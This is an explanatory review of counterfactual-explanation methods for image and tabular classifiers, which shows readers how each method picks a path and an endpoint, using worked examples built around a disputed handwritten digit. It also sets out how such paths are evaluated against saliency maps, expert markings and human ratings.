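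One of the ECINN experiments shows why exact codes matter. Hvilshøj and colleagues gave MNIST digits random labels and added one white pixel to the left-hand column of each image, with its position indicating the label, so the digit carried no information about the class. ECINN left the digit the same but removed the white pixel in its tipping-point pictures and moved it to the new class's position in its convincing ones. An autoencoder that dropped the pixel would add at most 1 to its squared error, and a path that started from its reconstruction might never show the only feature the classifier used.

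On ordinary MNIST digits, ECINN kept the slant and stroke width and took 0.0025 seconds per counterfactual, compared with about 22 seconds for the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Many tipping-point digits could pass for either class, even to a person. Faces were harder for ECINN, which had trouble opening and closing mouths and left small artefacts in some pictures. Hvilshøj and colleagues expect a network about five times as large to fix the artefacts.

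ECINN's main drawback is that it can explain only classifiers of this kind. Training them also requires a compromise between accurate labels and good pictures. If an ordinary network labelled the writer's digit, ECINN would explain a different classifier's decision, the mistake a faithful endpoint was meant to prevent. *CeFlow* (2023) applies a similar shift between class averages to tabular data.

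### Recovering a code in diffusion and flow-matching models

Most current image generators create pictures from noise, and they differ in how they take in an existing picture. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) reviews the options. One group of diffusion methods adds some noise to the input, then removes it while steering towards the claimed class. This doesn't recover an exact code, because the noise destroys fine detail and the model replaces it with detail that is plausible for such a picture. A curled foot could survive a little noise but not a lot. A 2026 method called MaskDiME limits the changes to one region of the picture, which should help preserve everything outside it.

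Flow matching offers a more direct way to recover the noise that corresponds to a picture. The model learns a velocity for every point and time. Following these velocities turns noise into a picture, and following them backwards recovers the noise. *LeapFactual* (2025) does this in the latent space of a VAE. It encodes the input, runs the model backwards under the assigned class, and then runs it forwards under the claimed class. It repeats this "leap" several times, and each leap requires another decoding and classifier query.

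The backward run is exact in theory, but a computer takes steps of finite size, which introduces error. For example, if a number starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own value for one unit of time, ten simple steps take it to 2.59, and ten steps back return it to 0.90 instead of 1. With a hundred steps each way, it returns to 0.99. More steps or a better solver can make this error as small as needed, but they don't reduce the VAE's own errors, and LeapFactual's process still starts with the VAE's encoder and ends with its decoder. Sevellec and colleagues name the VAE's reconstruction quality as a limit on the counterfactuals. Even an accurate code may be a poor place to start a path, as Bodin and colleagues found with codes that rebuilt their photographs well but interpolated badly.

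CounterFlow avoids the code altogether. Its velocities carry pictures of one class directly to pictures of another, in pixels. For training, it pairs each picture with the most similar one from a random batch of the target class, using a VAE only to judge similarity. If $x_0$ is a 2 and $x_1$ is the 7 paired with it, the network sees points on the line

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

and learns to predict the velocity $x_1-x_0$. A second loss, which grows with $t$, pushes the result towards the class that the user asked for. To explain a new digit, the program starts from the digit itself and follows the velocities. The reconstruction gap at the start is zero by construction, and the examples keep the stroke thickness and slant of the original digits.

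The training points along the path are pixel blends, so halfway along, a well-trained model should produce something close to a 2 and a 7 printed on top of each other. This is a problem for a row of pictures, where the writer needs to see what changed as the label did, but not for CounterFlow, which is meant to show a source and a counterfactual side by side.

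## How do other methods choose the route and the destination?

In the plaintiff scenario, a person chooses the representative 7 at the end of the row, and the path runs in a straight line to its code. A path can also curve, and it can end at the first picture that scores high enough or at a typical 7 that nobody wrote. These choices affect what the writer of the disputed digit sees, even when the classifier and the digit stay the same.

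### Stopping at the first high score

The slope-following search in *Latent-CF* stops when the claimed-class score reaches a target. It needs no chosen destination, so nobody can pick a flattering representative of the class. With a target of 0.5, the last picture is just past a two-class boundary, and a digit that starts at 0.40 may need only a slightly straighter foot. With a target of 0.99, the same search goes much further.

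The search can also fail to reach the requested class. If a classifier computes its score $f$ from a margin $m$ as $1/(1+e^{-m})$, the slope of the score with respect to the margin is $f(1-f)$. That slope is 0.0475 at a score of 0.05 but only about 0.0001 at a score of 0.0001, so the search has almost no slope to follow when it starts from a digit that the classifier confidently calls a 2. *LeapFactual* tests a similar search, with an added penalty for moving away from the original, on Morpho-MNIST, a version of MNIST with tools for measuring strokes. The classifier gave the requested label to only 83% of the finished pictures, and the paper attributes most of the failures to vanishing slopes.

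### Learned prototypes

*Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) replaces the chosen representative with several prototypes per class. Its method, LAPACE, is meant for people who want a different decision, such as rejected loan applicants, but it can also be applied to a disputed digit.

The program first asks the classifier to label every training example. It then trains a VAE on those labels, whether they are right or wrong. An ordinary VAE has one Gaussian prior for all codes, but this one has several Gaussian clusters and reserves some of them for each class. For an example $x$ with the classifier's label $y$, the loss is

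$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x\mid z)+\log\frac{q(z\mid x,c,y)}{p(z\mid c)}+\log\frac{q(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid y)}\right]$$

where $c$ is the cluster. The first term is the reconstruction error. The next one pulls each code towards its cluster, and also pulls the cluster towards its codes, because the program learns the cluster's mean and spread during training. The last term compares the encoder's choice of cluster with an even split among the clusters of class $y$. With three clusters for 7, assigning a picture to one of them with certainty costs ln 3, or about 1.1, and an even split costs nothing. The clusters therefore stay distinct only if separate writing styles save enough on the other two terms. In practice, each term has its own weight.

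The mean of each cluster is a code, and the decoder turns it into a prototype. To explain the writer's digit, LAPACE encodes it, draws a straight line to every prototype of class 7, decodes points along each line and submits the resulting pictures to the classifier. Three prototypes give three rows of pictures. The procedure needs only labels, one for each training example and one for each picture in the rows, so it works with a classifier behind a web service.

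Training the autoencoder on the classifier's own labels can reveal systematic errors that matter in a dispute. Suppose the classifier labels most crossed 7s as 2s. The autoencoder then learns them as 2s, and one of its prototypes for 2 may look like a crossed 7, which would be strong evidence for the writer. But the labels don't include the classifier's scores, so training treats a digit that scores 0.55 for 2 the same as one that scores 0.99. The autoencoder therefore gets no direct information about where the classifier's confidence is low.

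Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method by turning a 5 into three differently written 7s, one of which has a dash across it. They then remove the dash by penalising bright pixels in that part of the picture and correcting the latent code at each step. Someone who never crosses their 7s could ask for the same correction. However, Jiang and colleagues trained this autoencoder on MNIST's true labels, so the pictures show how the method works but don't explain any classifier's decision.

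The team measured LAPACE's results on four tabular datasets, which cover credit, wine quality, income and reoffending. On each, they explained a random forest and a neural network, using five prototypes per class. They compared five other methods with three points on LAPACE's paths: the first point with the new label, the prototype at the end, and a point midway between them.

| Property | Result for LAPACE |
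|---|---|
| The classifier gives the requested label | Always, as with every other method except one |
| Closeness to the input | Two methods based on nearest neighbours did best, and the first point on the path was comparable |
| Plausibility, judged by the density of nearby real data | Best on every dataset and classifier |
| Variety among the counterfactuals | Better than two rivals on the datasets with categories, worse on the two without |
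| Same label from 20 retrained classifiers | 100% for prototypes, lower for earlier points |
| Same answer after small changes to the input | Perfect for prototypes |
| Meeting limits that a user sets on the features | 100%, against 74% to 100% for two versions of a rival |
| Running time | Second fastest, once the autoencoder is trained |

The prototypes for a class are perfectly stable because they are the same for every input. Any method that gave every input the same explanation would score just as well. The first point with the new label depends on the input and is probably more useful to someone disputing a label, but it isn't guaranteed to be stable.

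The classifier gave every prototype the intended label in these experiments, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this depends on successful training, so the prototypes also need checking. The autoencoder copied some datasets better than others: new classifiers trained on its synthetic examples lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on the two datasets without categorical features, but about 13 on the income data.

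On the credit and wine data, the average score for the requested class rose steadily along the paths, although training did not penalise decreases. One person's score could still fall along a path even if the average rises.

Shared prototypes make disputes easier to compare. If two people dispute the labels of two different 7s, both rows come from the same autoencoder and lead to the same endpoints, so the operator can't give one person a more favourable 7. Shared prototypes are less useful to an objector with a particular comparison in mind. Suppose the classifier labelled a colleague's 7 correctly, and the writer asks why it treated two such similar digits differently. A path to a prototype might straighten the foot, add a crossbar and thicken the strokes, even though the colleague's digit has a curled foot and no crossbar. The relevant path runs from the writer's digit to the colleague's.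 The same autoencoder can draw it, but the path then ends at a reconstruction of one particular digit, and the guarantee of stability no longer applies.

### One concept at a time

A straight line through latent space changes everything at once. *VAE-CE* (2021) changes one concept per step and finds the order with a shortest-path search. Suppose the disputed digit and the chosen 7 differ in the foot, the crossbar and the length of the top stroke. The eight combinations of old and new features form the corners of a cube, and each edge changes one feature. Six routes lead from the disputed digit to the 7 in three steps.

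The search needs a cost for each edge. A simple one, for illustration, is

$$\text{cost}(u\to v)=\bigl(1-r(v)\bigr)+\bigl(1-s(u,v)\bigr)$$

where $r(v)$ is the estimated probability that the new picture is real and $s(u,v)$ is the estimated probability that the two pictures differ in only one concept. Take just the foot and the crossbar, with $s=0.9$ for every edge and $r=1$ for the final picture. If straightening the foot first gives a picture with $r=0.8$, that route costs 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If adding the crossbar first gives an odd-looking crossed 2 with $r=0.2$, that route costs 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The search straightens the foot first.

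With ten features, there are 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 corners. A shortest-path algorithm stores the shortest path to each corner, so it doesn't need to list the orders.

A row like this is easy to read because each change in the score comes from one feature. But the illustrative cost doesn't use the classifier's score, so minimizing it gives the order with the cleanest pictures, which may not reveal the most about the decision. The approach also depends on the autoencoder storing each concept in a separate part of the code. VAE-CE classifies inputs from its own codes, so, like ECINN, it can't explain an ordinary network that someone else trained.

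### Measuring steps by what changes in the picture

The slope that *Latent-CF* follows treats all steps of equal length in latent space as equally large, though one may leave the picture almost unchanged while another redraws it. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) correct for this in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*. Their method measures each step with the matrix from the fixed-length path, which converts movement in latent space into distance between pictures. The jargon for such a rule is a *metric*, "pulled back" from the pictures to the codes. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, give the formulas as

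$$G(z)\approx J_\mu^{\top}J_\mu+J_\sigma^{\top}J_\sigma,\qquad r=G(z)^{-1}\nabla_z\ell,\qquad z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the claimed-class score rises, and $\eta$ is the step size. $J_\mu$ is a table of how the decoder's average picture changes with each number in the code, and $J_\sigma$ is the same for the decoder's spread. The second part of $G$ penalizes steps where the decoder's uncertainty changes quickly.

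An example with a two-number code shows what the correction does. Suppose that increasing the first number by 1 changes the picture by 1 unit, and increasing the second by 1 changes it by 10 units. The spread is constant, so

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose also that a small increase in the first number raises the score at a rate of 1, and a small increase in the second raises it at a rate of 5. The ordinary search moves in the direction (1, 5), almost entirely along the second number. The corrected search divides these rates by 1 and 100 and moves in the direction (1, 0.05), almost entirely along the first. Per unit of change in the picture, the score rises at a rate of 0.52 with the ordinary search and 1.12 with the corrected one, so the writer would see a smaller change from the corrected search for the same gain in score.

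Pegios and colleagues also have a version that measures distance in the classifier's last layer of features instead of in pixels. A step then counts as large if it changes those features a lot, so both the direction and the length of a step depend on the classifier. This version needs access to the classifier's internals, while the pixel version needs only its gradient.

The correction has a cost, which appears when it meets the normalizing flows that Dombrowski and colleagues use. Their flow suppresses adversarial noise because a step in the code barely moves the picture in noisy directions. Dividing by $G$ undoes this. The change in the picture becomes

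$$J\,(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\,\nabla_x f_c$$

times the step size, if the spread is constant. When the code has as many numbers as the picture, as in a flow, $J$ is square and can be inverted, and everything in front of the slope cancels out. What remains is an ordinary step in pixel space, with all its adversarial noise. A decoder with a short code can't produce most of that noise, so the corrected search is safer there, but only to the extent that the decoder can't draw patterns that fool the classifier.

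### Distances from a robust network

Zaher and colleagues make a related criticism. Powerful image generators can produce realistic pictures that fool a classifier, and measuring distance by pixels or by an ordinary classifier's features doesn't place those pictures far away. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, instead measures distance with the features of a *robust* network, which is trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations have little effect on its output. The more a change to the image alters those features, the more distance it adds.

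The search works on the whole path instead of a single point. It starts with a straight line between the code of the disputed picture and the code of a real example from the claimed class, and divides the line into $T$ steps. It then moves the points in between to reduce an energy:

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\bigl\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $h_k$ is the output of the robust network's layer $k$, $w_k$ is a weight that keeps large layers from dominating, and $\delta t$ is $1/T$. Because the changes are squared, minimising the energy discourages jumps as well as detours, whereas the fixed-length path did not discourage jumps. If the features have to change by 6 units over six steps, even steps give a sum of squares of 6 and a single jump gives 36.

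After 200 rounds, the search lets the far end of the path move. Over another 300 rounds, it lowers the energy and a classification loss together. Every 50 rounds, it multiplies the weight of the classification loss by five, moves the end to the nearest picture on the path with the claimed label, and fills in more points. The end of the path kept its new label in 95% of cases with the increasing weight, but in only 37% with a small fixed weight.

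Zaher and colleagues tested the method on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, on human faces, and on healthy and diseased leaves. The comparison methods were REVISE, which searches latent space with a penalty on pixel distance, a plain search that follows the slope, and both versions of the method by Pegios and colleagues. The results for the animals include these:

| Method | Distance in pixels | Distance in robust features | Distance from real pictures of the class | Label changed |
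|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | 98% |
| Plain search | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | 92% |
| Pegios and colleagues, pixel metric | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 96% |
| Pegios and colleagues, classifier metric | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 94% |
| Zaher and colleagues | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 95% |

The fourth column also uses a robust network. REVISE stays closest in pixels and changes the label most often, but many of its changes look like adversarial noise, as expected when a method minimises pixel distance. How often a path changes the label is therefore not a reliable way to judge it.

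The new method does best on measures that resemble what it minimises. To reduce this overlap, Zaher and colleagues measured robust distance with a different robust network from the one that shaped the paths. The method also led, by a smaller margin, on two standard measures of realism and similarity that use ordinary networks. The comparison with Pegios and colleagues' method is weaker. Their code wasn't public and they had worked with VAEs and tabular data, so Zaher and colleagues rebuilt the method for a different kind of generator.

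The new paths' advantage over straight lines looks too large. The average perceptual change between neighbouring pictures was 0.07 along the new paths and 0.51 along straight lines between the same ends, but the ends differed by only 0.24 on average in the main comparison. If the two measurements are comparable, the average step along a straight line changed the picture by about twice the difference between its ends. The generator could be that erratic, but the measurement may also exaggerate the gap.

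The first stage keeps the chosen 7 at the end of the row, as the plaintiff scenario requires, but the second replaces it with something closer to the disputed digit. In tests with 15 different starting examples per picture, the finished counterfactuals for turning cats into dogs differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random pictures of dogs did. This protects the writer of the 7 from an operator who picks a strange representative, but it also means that the second stage won't preserve a path to one particular 7.

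The energy doesn't include the disputed classifier, so the first stage gives the same row of pictures for every classifier. Readers can easily compare two classifiers when both sets of scores are printed under that row. But the route isn't chosen to reveal a brittle feature that the disputed classifier relies on. If specks from a scanner caused the wrong label, a path that changes the foot and the top stroke may never isolate the specks. The method also takes 3.4 minutes per picture on a high-end graphics processor, for ten steps at 512 × 512 pixels.

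### Removing one class and adding another

*LeapFactual* approaches the route differently. It tries to separate what makes a digit a 2 or a 7 from everything else about it, and to change only the class. Its backward and forward runs through a flow-matching model are useful because of how the model learns. Training draws a random noise code $z_0$ and the VAE code $z_1$ of a real picture, together with the classifier's label $c$ for that picture. The model $v$ then minimises

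$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert v(t,z,c)-(z_1-z_0)\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad z=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,z_1$$

The noise has the same distribution for every class, and the model always receives the label separately, so it can turn the same noise into a 2 or a 7 depending on the label. Running the model backwards from an image of a 2, with the label 2, should remove what the label supplied and leave the slant, thickness and other features. Running it forwards with the label 7 should then produce a 7 in the same handwriting. The paper proves that the backward run loses exactly the class information, but the proof assumes ideal training, which a real model only approximates.

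A toy example in the paper has four classes centred at (±0.25, ±0.25). A code of (0.30, 0.20) from the class centred at (0.25, 0.25) is offset from that centre by (0.05, −0.05). Changing the code's class to the one centred at (−0.25, 0.25) should keep the offset and give roughly (−0.20, 0.20).

One full replacement would produce a counterfactual but no path, so the method takes partial steps, each removing a little of the 2 and adding a little of the 7. With a step size of 0.1, each step moves the toy code by about (−0.05, 0), so the code crosses a boundary at zero on about the seventh step. If the picture passes through a third class on the way, the program then removes that class. Once the classifier labels the picture a 7, the program removes and adds the same class, so the two runs cancel out and the path stops by itself.

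On Morpho-MNIST, the classifier gave the requested label to 98.7% of these pictures, compared with 94.2% for an autoencoder that swaps the label in one step. The strokes also changed less in thickness, length and slant. The method needs only labels, so a person could provide them instead of the classifier. The paper tests this with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, in place of a human judge of smiles. After 20 steps, CLIP gave the requested label to 99.3% of the faces.

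A path that stops at the first image the classifier labels a 7 ends at that classifier's boundary, which may be in the wrong place. The method can continue past the boundary by running slightly further forwards than backwards, so that the two runs no longer cancel out and the image gains more of the claimed class. In an experiment on ten types of galaxy, a weaker classifier was trained on 20% of the data and a stronger one on all of it. The stronger classifier gave the same label to only 47% of the counterfactuals that stopped at the weaker one's boundary. After 25 extra steps this rose to 82%, although the images had also moved further from the originals.

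The extra steps made the pictures better training data too. Adding the ordinary counterfactuals to the weaker classifier's training set lowered its accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding the extended ones raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real data gave 85.3%.

*LeapFactual* describes the extended counterfactuals as closer to the true boundary, but it uses a classifier that is wrong about 15% of the time to stand in for the truth. Pushing a picture deeper into any class would probably make a second classifier more likely to agree. In a dispute, the two sides disagree about where the true boundary is, so the writer should read the row in two parts. The part up to the change of label concerns the decision, and the rest shows what the generator has learned about typical 7s from the classifier's labels.

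### Using a general image generator

Most of these methods need a generator for the kind of picture in dispute. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) uses large pretrained generators without further training, including Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs. This made it possible to produce counterfactual faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. For a hair-colour classifier, the method identified blue eyes, which tend to occur with blond hair, as a confounding feature that a lower-resolution method missed.

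One method steers the generator with a smoothed copy of the classifier, because the classifier's own slopes tend to lead to adversarial noise. In a test on hair colour, 44.4% of the pictures that changed the classifier's label also changed the label from a smoothed copy when the original slopes were used, compared with 86.7% when the smoothed slopes were used. But the copy used to check the pictures had similar training to the copy that steered them, which accounts for some of this agreement. An older version of the method, with a generator trained for the task, reached 100%.

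Zeid and Bender can also ask for a second counterfactual that leaves the regions changed by the first one alone. If the first straightens the foot of the writer's digit, the second must produce a 7 some other way, perhaps by changing the top stroke. Together, the two pictures show the writer more than one way to get to a 7, which a single row of images does not.

### The choices side by side

| Method | Destination | Route | Access to the classifier | What is guaranteed |
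|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ojeda and colleagues | A chosen representative | Straight line, with the autoencoder retrained | Scores in principle, slopes in practice | Nothing exactly, since the penalties only discourage faults |
| *Latent-CF* | First picture to reach a target score | Follows the score's slope | Slope | The target score, if the search succeeds |
| Jiang and colleagues | Several learned prototypes | Straight lines | Labels | The same destinations for every input |
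| *VAE-CE* | A chosen example | One concept at a time | Supplies its own classifier | One concept per step, if the codes separate the concepts |
| Pegios and colleagues | Wherever the search changes the label | Slope corrected for change in the picture or features | Slope, and internal features in one version | The steepest rise in score per unit of change, for very small steps |
| Zaher and colleagues | A real example at first, then a closer picture | A curve with low energy in robust features | Slope at the end of the path | Nothing exactly |
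| *LeapFactual* | First picture with the new label, or further | Removes one class and adds another | Labels | A label check after every step |
| Zeid and Bender | A picture found by the generator | Follows a smoothed copy of the classifier | Scores, to train the copy | Nothing until the original classifier checks the result |

### What changes with the route

Suppose two methods explain the same digit with the same classifier, and both end at the same 7. The scores at the two ends are then fixed, and so is the total rise between them. The route decides how that rise is divided among the changes in the picture. Take a digit with a curled foot and a short top stroke, and a classifier that separates only 2s from 7s:

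| | Short top stroke | Long top stroke |
|---|---|---|
| Curled foot | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Straight foot | 0.60 | 0.95 |

If a route straightens the foot and then lengthens the top stroke, the score for 7 rises from 0.05 to 0.60 and then to 0.95. The label changes with the foot, which seems to account for 0.55 of the rise, and the top stroke for 0.35. If the route lengthens the top stroke first, the score rises from 0.05 to 0.55 and then to 0.95. The label now changes with the top stroke, which seems to account for 0.50, and the foot for 0.40. A straight line in latent space may change both at once, in which case the writer can't tell how much each contributed.

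Every score in these rows is correct, and neither order of changes is the true one. But concluding from the first row alone that the foot caused the label would mislead the writer. The four scores in the grid don't depend on the route, and they show that either change would have been enough.

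## How are such paths tested, and what was found?

Ojeda and colleagues compare their paths with older kinds of explanation by turning each path into a saliency map, altering the pixels that the map ranks highest, and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. If the map is good, altering a few pixels should change the score a lot.

For a row of $n$ pictures that leads from the disputed digit $x_0$ towards the claimed class, the map is

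$$s=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[f_c(x_j)-f_a(x_j)\bigr]\,(x_j-x_0)$$

averaged over several sampled paths. Each pixel's change from the original counts negatively while the classifier prefers the assigned class, and positively once it prefers the claimed one. Suppose a classifier that only separates 2s from 7s gives four pictures scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95 for 7. The weights in the square brackets are then −0.9, −0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and three pixels might get these values:

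| Pixel | Change from the original in each picture | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|
| In a crossbar that appears | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 1 | 0.36 |
| In a foot that disappears | 0, −0.1, −0.7, −1 | −0.36 |
| In a smudge that comes and goes early | 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | −0.18 |

The map sensibly puts more weight on changes that remain after the label switches. But it gives a negative value to a pixel that darkens, even if losing that part of the foot switched the label.

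The program then alters every pixel whose value in the map is above a chosen percentile, and divides the resulting change in the log-odds of the assigned class by the fraction of pixels altered. The log-odds of a score $p$ are $\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is 0 at a score of 0.5, 2.9 at 0.95 and 4.6 at 0.99. A small drop in the score from 0.99 to 0.95 is therefore a large drop in log-odds.

### An ambiguous table

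Ojeda and colleagues give results for eight versions of their method and four ordinary saliency maps. Half of the versions use a VAE and half a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE), which matches the codes of the whole dataset to the prior instead of matching each picture's cloud. The names of the costs below are a reading of the table's abbreviations. Here are four of the path models and all four comparison maps:

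| Source of the map | max | min | mean | random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, hesitation and transformation costs | 41.97 | 3.52 | 25.47 | 41.08 |
| VAE, transformation cost | 22.43 | 1.59 | 17.87 | 18.88 |
| WAE, hesitation and transformation costs | 21.11 | 25.38 | 6.34 | 16.94 |
| WAE, length cost | 1.35 | 7.63 | 4.76 | 2.60 |
| Plain gradients | 18.80 | 12.13 | 12.12 | 18.62 |
| Smoothed gradients | 2.63 | 16.80 | 10.18 | 3.97 |
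| Guided gradients | 25.26 | 4.65 | 2.52 | 15.53 |
| "Mask" | 4.28 | 0.25 | 3.41 | 3.24 |

The slides don't define the four columns, but each most likely names the value that replaces the chosen pixels: the brightest possible, the darkest possible, the average or a random one. "Max" and "min" can't be the largest and smallest results from one set of pictures, because "min" is higher in three of the twelve rows.

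This reading would explain the first row. If the pictures are white digits on black and the map keeps its signs, the highest-ranked pixels are mostly places where a new stroke appears on the way to the other class. Those pixels are black in the original, so painting them white changes the score a lot, while painting them black changes it very little. But the third row doesn't fit this reading. It uses the same costs with a different autoencoder, and its "min" result is the best in the table.

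The units also have to be guessed. If 41.97 were the change in log-odds per percentage point of pixels altered, altering eight pixels of an MNIST digit would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁸, which isn't credible. If it is the change for altering the whole picture, altering 10% of the pixels changes the log-odds by about 4.2, enough to lower a score of 0.95 to 0.22.

A path model leads every column, but the table includes eight path models and only four other methods, and the path models' results under "max" range from the worst in the table to the best. Without error bars, a reader can't tell how much of that spread is noise. The table also has no row for an autoencoder trained without any action, so it can't show whether training through the classifier improved the maps or whether an ordinary latent path would have done as well.

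Even a clear win would be weak evidence about the row of pictures that a person sees. The map is an average over the pictures, so shuffling them would leave it unchanged, although their order is the main thing a path adds to a single counterfactual. Another weakness is that the test paints patches of pixels white or black, which produces pictures that nobody would write and that were not in the classifier's training data.

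### Maps against doctors' markings

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, also reduced paths to maps, but they looked at the pictures as well, and the two ways of judging disagreed. Their method, Latent Shift, explains the output of chest X-ray classifiers. It encodes an X-ray as $z$, computes the slope of the score once, and decodes points along a straight line in that direction:

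$$x_\lambda=D\Bigl(z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}\Bigr)$$

where $D$ is the decoder. A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the signs of disease that the classifier responds to, and a negative one removes them. The program joins the pictures into a short looping video, in which an enlarged heart, for instance, shrinks and grows. There is no representative example at the end. A search picks the range of $\lambda$, so that the score falls by 30% in one direction and rises by 5% in the other.

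The map shows each pixel's largest change from the reconstruction. Cohen and colleagues compared it with areas that experts had marked on the X-rays, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. For enlarged hearts, the path's map scored 0.33 and plain gradients scored 0.35 with the same classifier. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, every map scored 0.03 or less, although that classifier was reasonably good at detecting the condition. Low overlap is hard to interpret because if a classifier relies on something outside the lung, an accurate map should miss the expert's marking.

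The disagreement appeared when they varied the length of the autoencoder's code. Longer codes gave better overlap, but the changes in the videos were spotty and seemed unrelated to the disease. With shorter codes, the heart visibly changed size, even though the overlap was worse. Very short codes lost small features such as the ribs. If an overlap score can rank the worse video higher, a masking score might also rank the worse row of digits higher.

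The path did well on a different test. Cohen and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the maps each time. A map that depends on the classifier should soon stop resembling the original, and the path's map did so fastest. Guided gradients barely changed even when much of the network was randomised. Yet they beat plain gradients under "max" in the table from Ojeda and colleagues, so a map may do well at masking without depending much on what the classifier has learned.

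For X-rays with a positive label, the autoencoder's reconstruction scored 0.12 lower on average than the original, before any movement along the path. For a mass in the lung, the main classifier's average score fell from 0.61 to 0.49, below its threshold of 0.5. Many of the videos for lung masses would therefore start from a picture that the classifier no longer labels as showing a mass.

### The usual measures

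Most comparisons of counterfactual methods use a few numbers computed from the changed input rather than maps. One is *validity*, the share of counterfactuals that the classifier labels as requested, which can reach 100% even when the changes are only adversarial noise.

*Proximity* is the distance from the original, often measured as the sum of the absolute changes. For images, it poorly matches what people notice, as did pixel error in the endpoint penalty. *Sparsity* counts how many features changed, which is useful for a loan application with ten entries but much less so for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

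Plausibility is harder to define, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) computes three versions of it. The first is the average distance to the five nearest training examples, so near-copies of common digits score well and an unusual but genuine 7 scores badly. The second, the oracle score, multiplies the classifier's score for the new class by that of a second, independently trained classifier, so scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The second classifier is a useful check, but if both learned from the same wrongly labelled digits, they can make the same mistake. The third, the trust score, divides the distance to the nearest examples of any other class by the distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class. A generated 7 that is 4 units from real 7s and 6 units from the closest other class scores 1.5.

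*Stability* is tested by changing the input slightly, or retraining the classifier, and checking whether the explanation changes. Shared prototypes like those of Jiang and colleagues pass the first test automatically.

All of these measures apply to one picture at a time. A row that ends with a flawless 7 could score very well even if the label changed at a smudge in the middle. To help the writer, the program would have to report plausibility for every picture in the row, especially the two on either side of the boundary.

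A counterfactual can score well and still be uninformative. Rodriguez (2021) points out in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* that practitioners learn nothing new about biases in the model or the data from trivial counterfactuals. For example, if a smile classifier changes its label when a generator adds a smile, the counterfactual is valid, close and plausible, but people learn little from it.

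### Does the new label fit the picture?

Validity measures only whether the disputed classifier assigns a picture to the new class, not whether the picture really belongs there. This difference has practical consequences in recourse, where a person changes something to get a different decision, the subject of *Quantitatively Evaluating the Validity of Contrastive Generators for Recourse* (2023). For example, a loan applicant who finds a quirk that flips the classifier's label has not become any more likely to repay.

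Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, tested this with ophthalmologists. They used a diffusion model, steered by classifiers, to add signs of diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) to photographs of healthy retinas and to remove them from diseased ones. Ophthalmologists diagnose the condition from visible lesions.

The first experiment tested how realistic the generated pictures looked. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds, and had to pick out the generated one. In 80 trials each, they identified the diffusion pictures 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists spotted pictures from an older method, which changes the pixels directly using a robust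 classifier, 90.4% of the time, and the AI researchers spotted them 80.6% of the time. The odds of detection were about 12 times as high for these pictures as for the diffusion pictures.

In the second experiment, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed disease serious enough for a referral. The correct answer for a generated photograph was the class it was generated to show. The ophthalmologists were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones (odds ratio 0.83, p = 0.6).

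This is a much better test than validity because the graders didn't have to agree with the classifier, but it is small. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65. Starting from 81%, that is compatible with anything between about 64% and 88% on generated photographs. Ilanchezian and colleagues also chose generated pictures that more than five participants had already mistaken for real, so the result applies to the generator's more convincing pictures. The real set included a few severe cases, which are easier.

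Neither experiment tested whether the pictures helped anyone understand the classifier. This matters because the lesions that the graders recognised may owe as much to a second classifier as to the ordinary one. The ordinary classifier's slope often produced barely noticeable lesions, so to get clear ones the method uses the slope of a second, robust classifier, adjusted to stay close to the first one's. The generated images were also less realistic for optical coherence tomography, another kind of retinal scan, where experts picked them out more often than chance.

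### Computed measures against people's ratings

Liedeker and colleagues tested whether the usual measures capture what people want from an explanation, which would make experiments like these less necessary. They used 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, each presented as a table with the changed entries highlighted. After exclusions, the analysis included 167 people recruited online. Each person rated 12 counterfactuals on criteria such as whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

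They then compared the ratings with seven computed measures. Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated statistically significantly with the combined rating. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the rating. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1.

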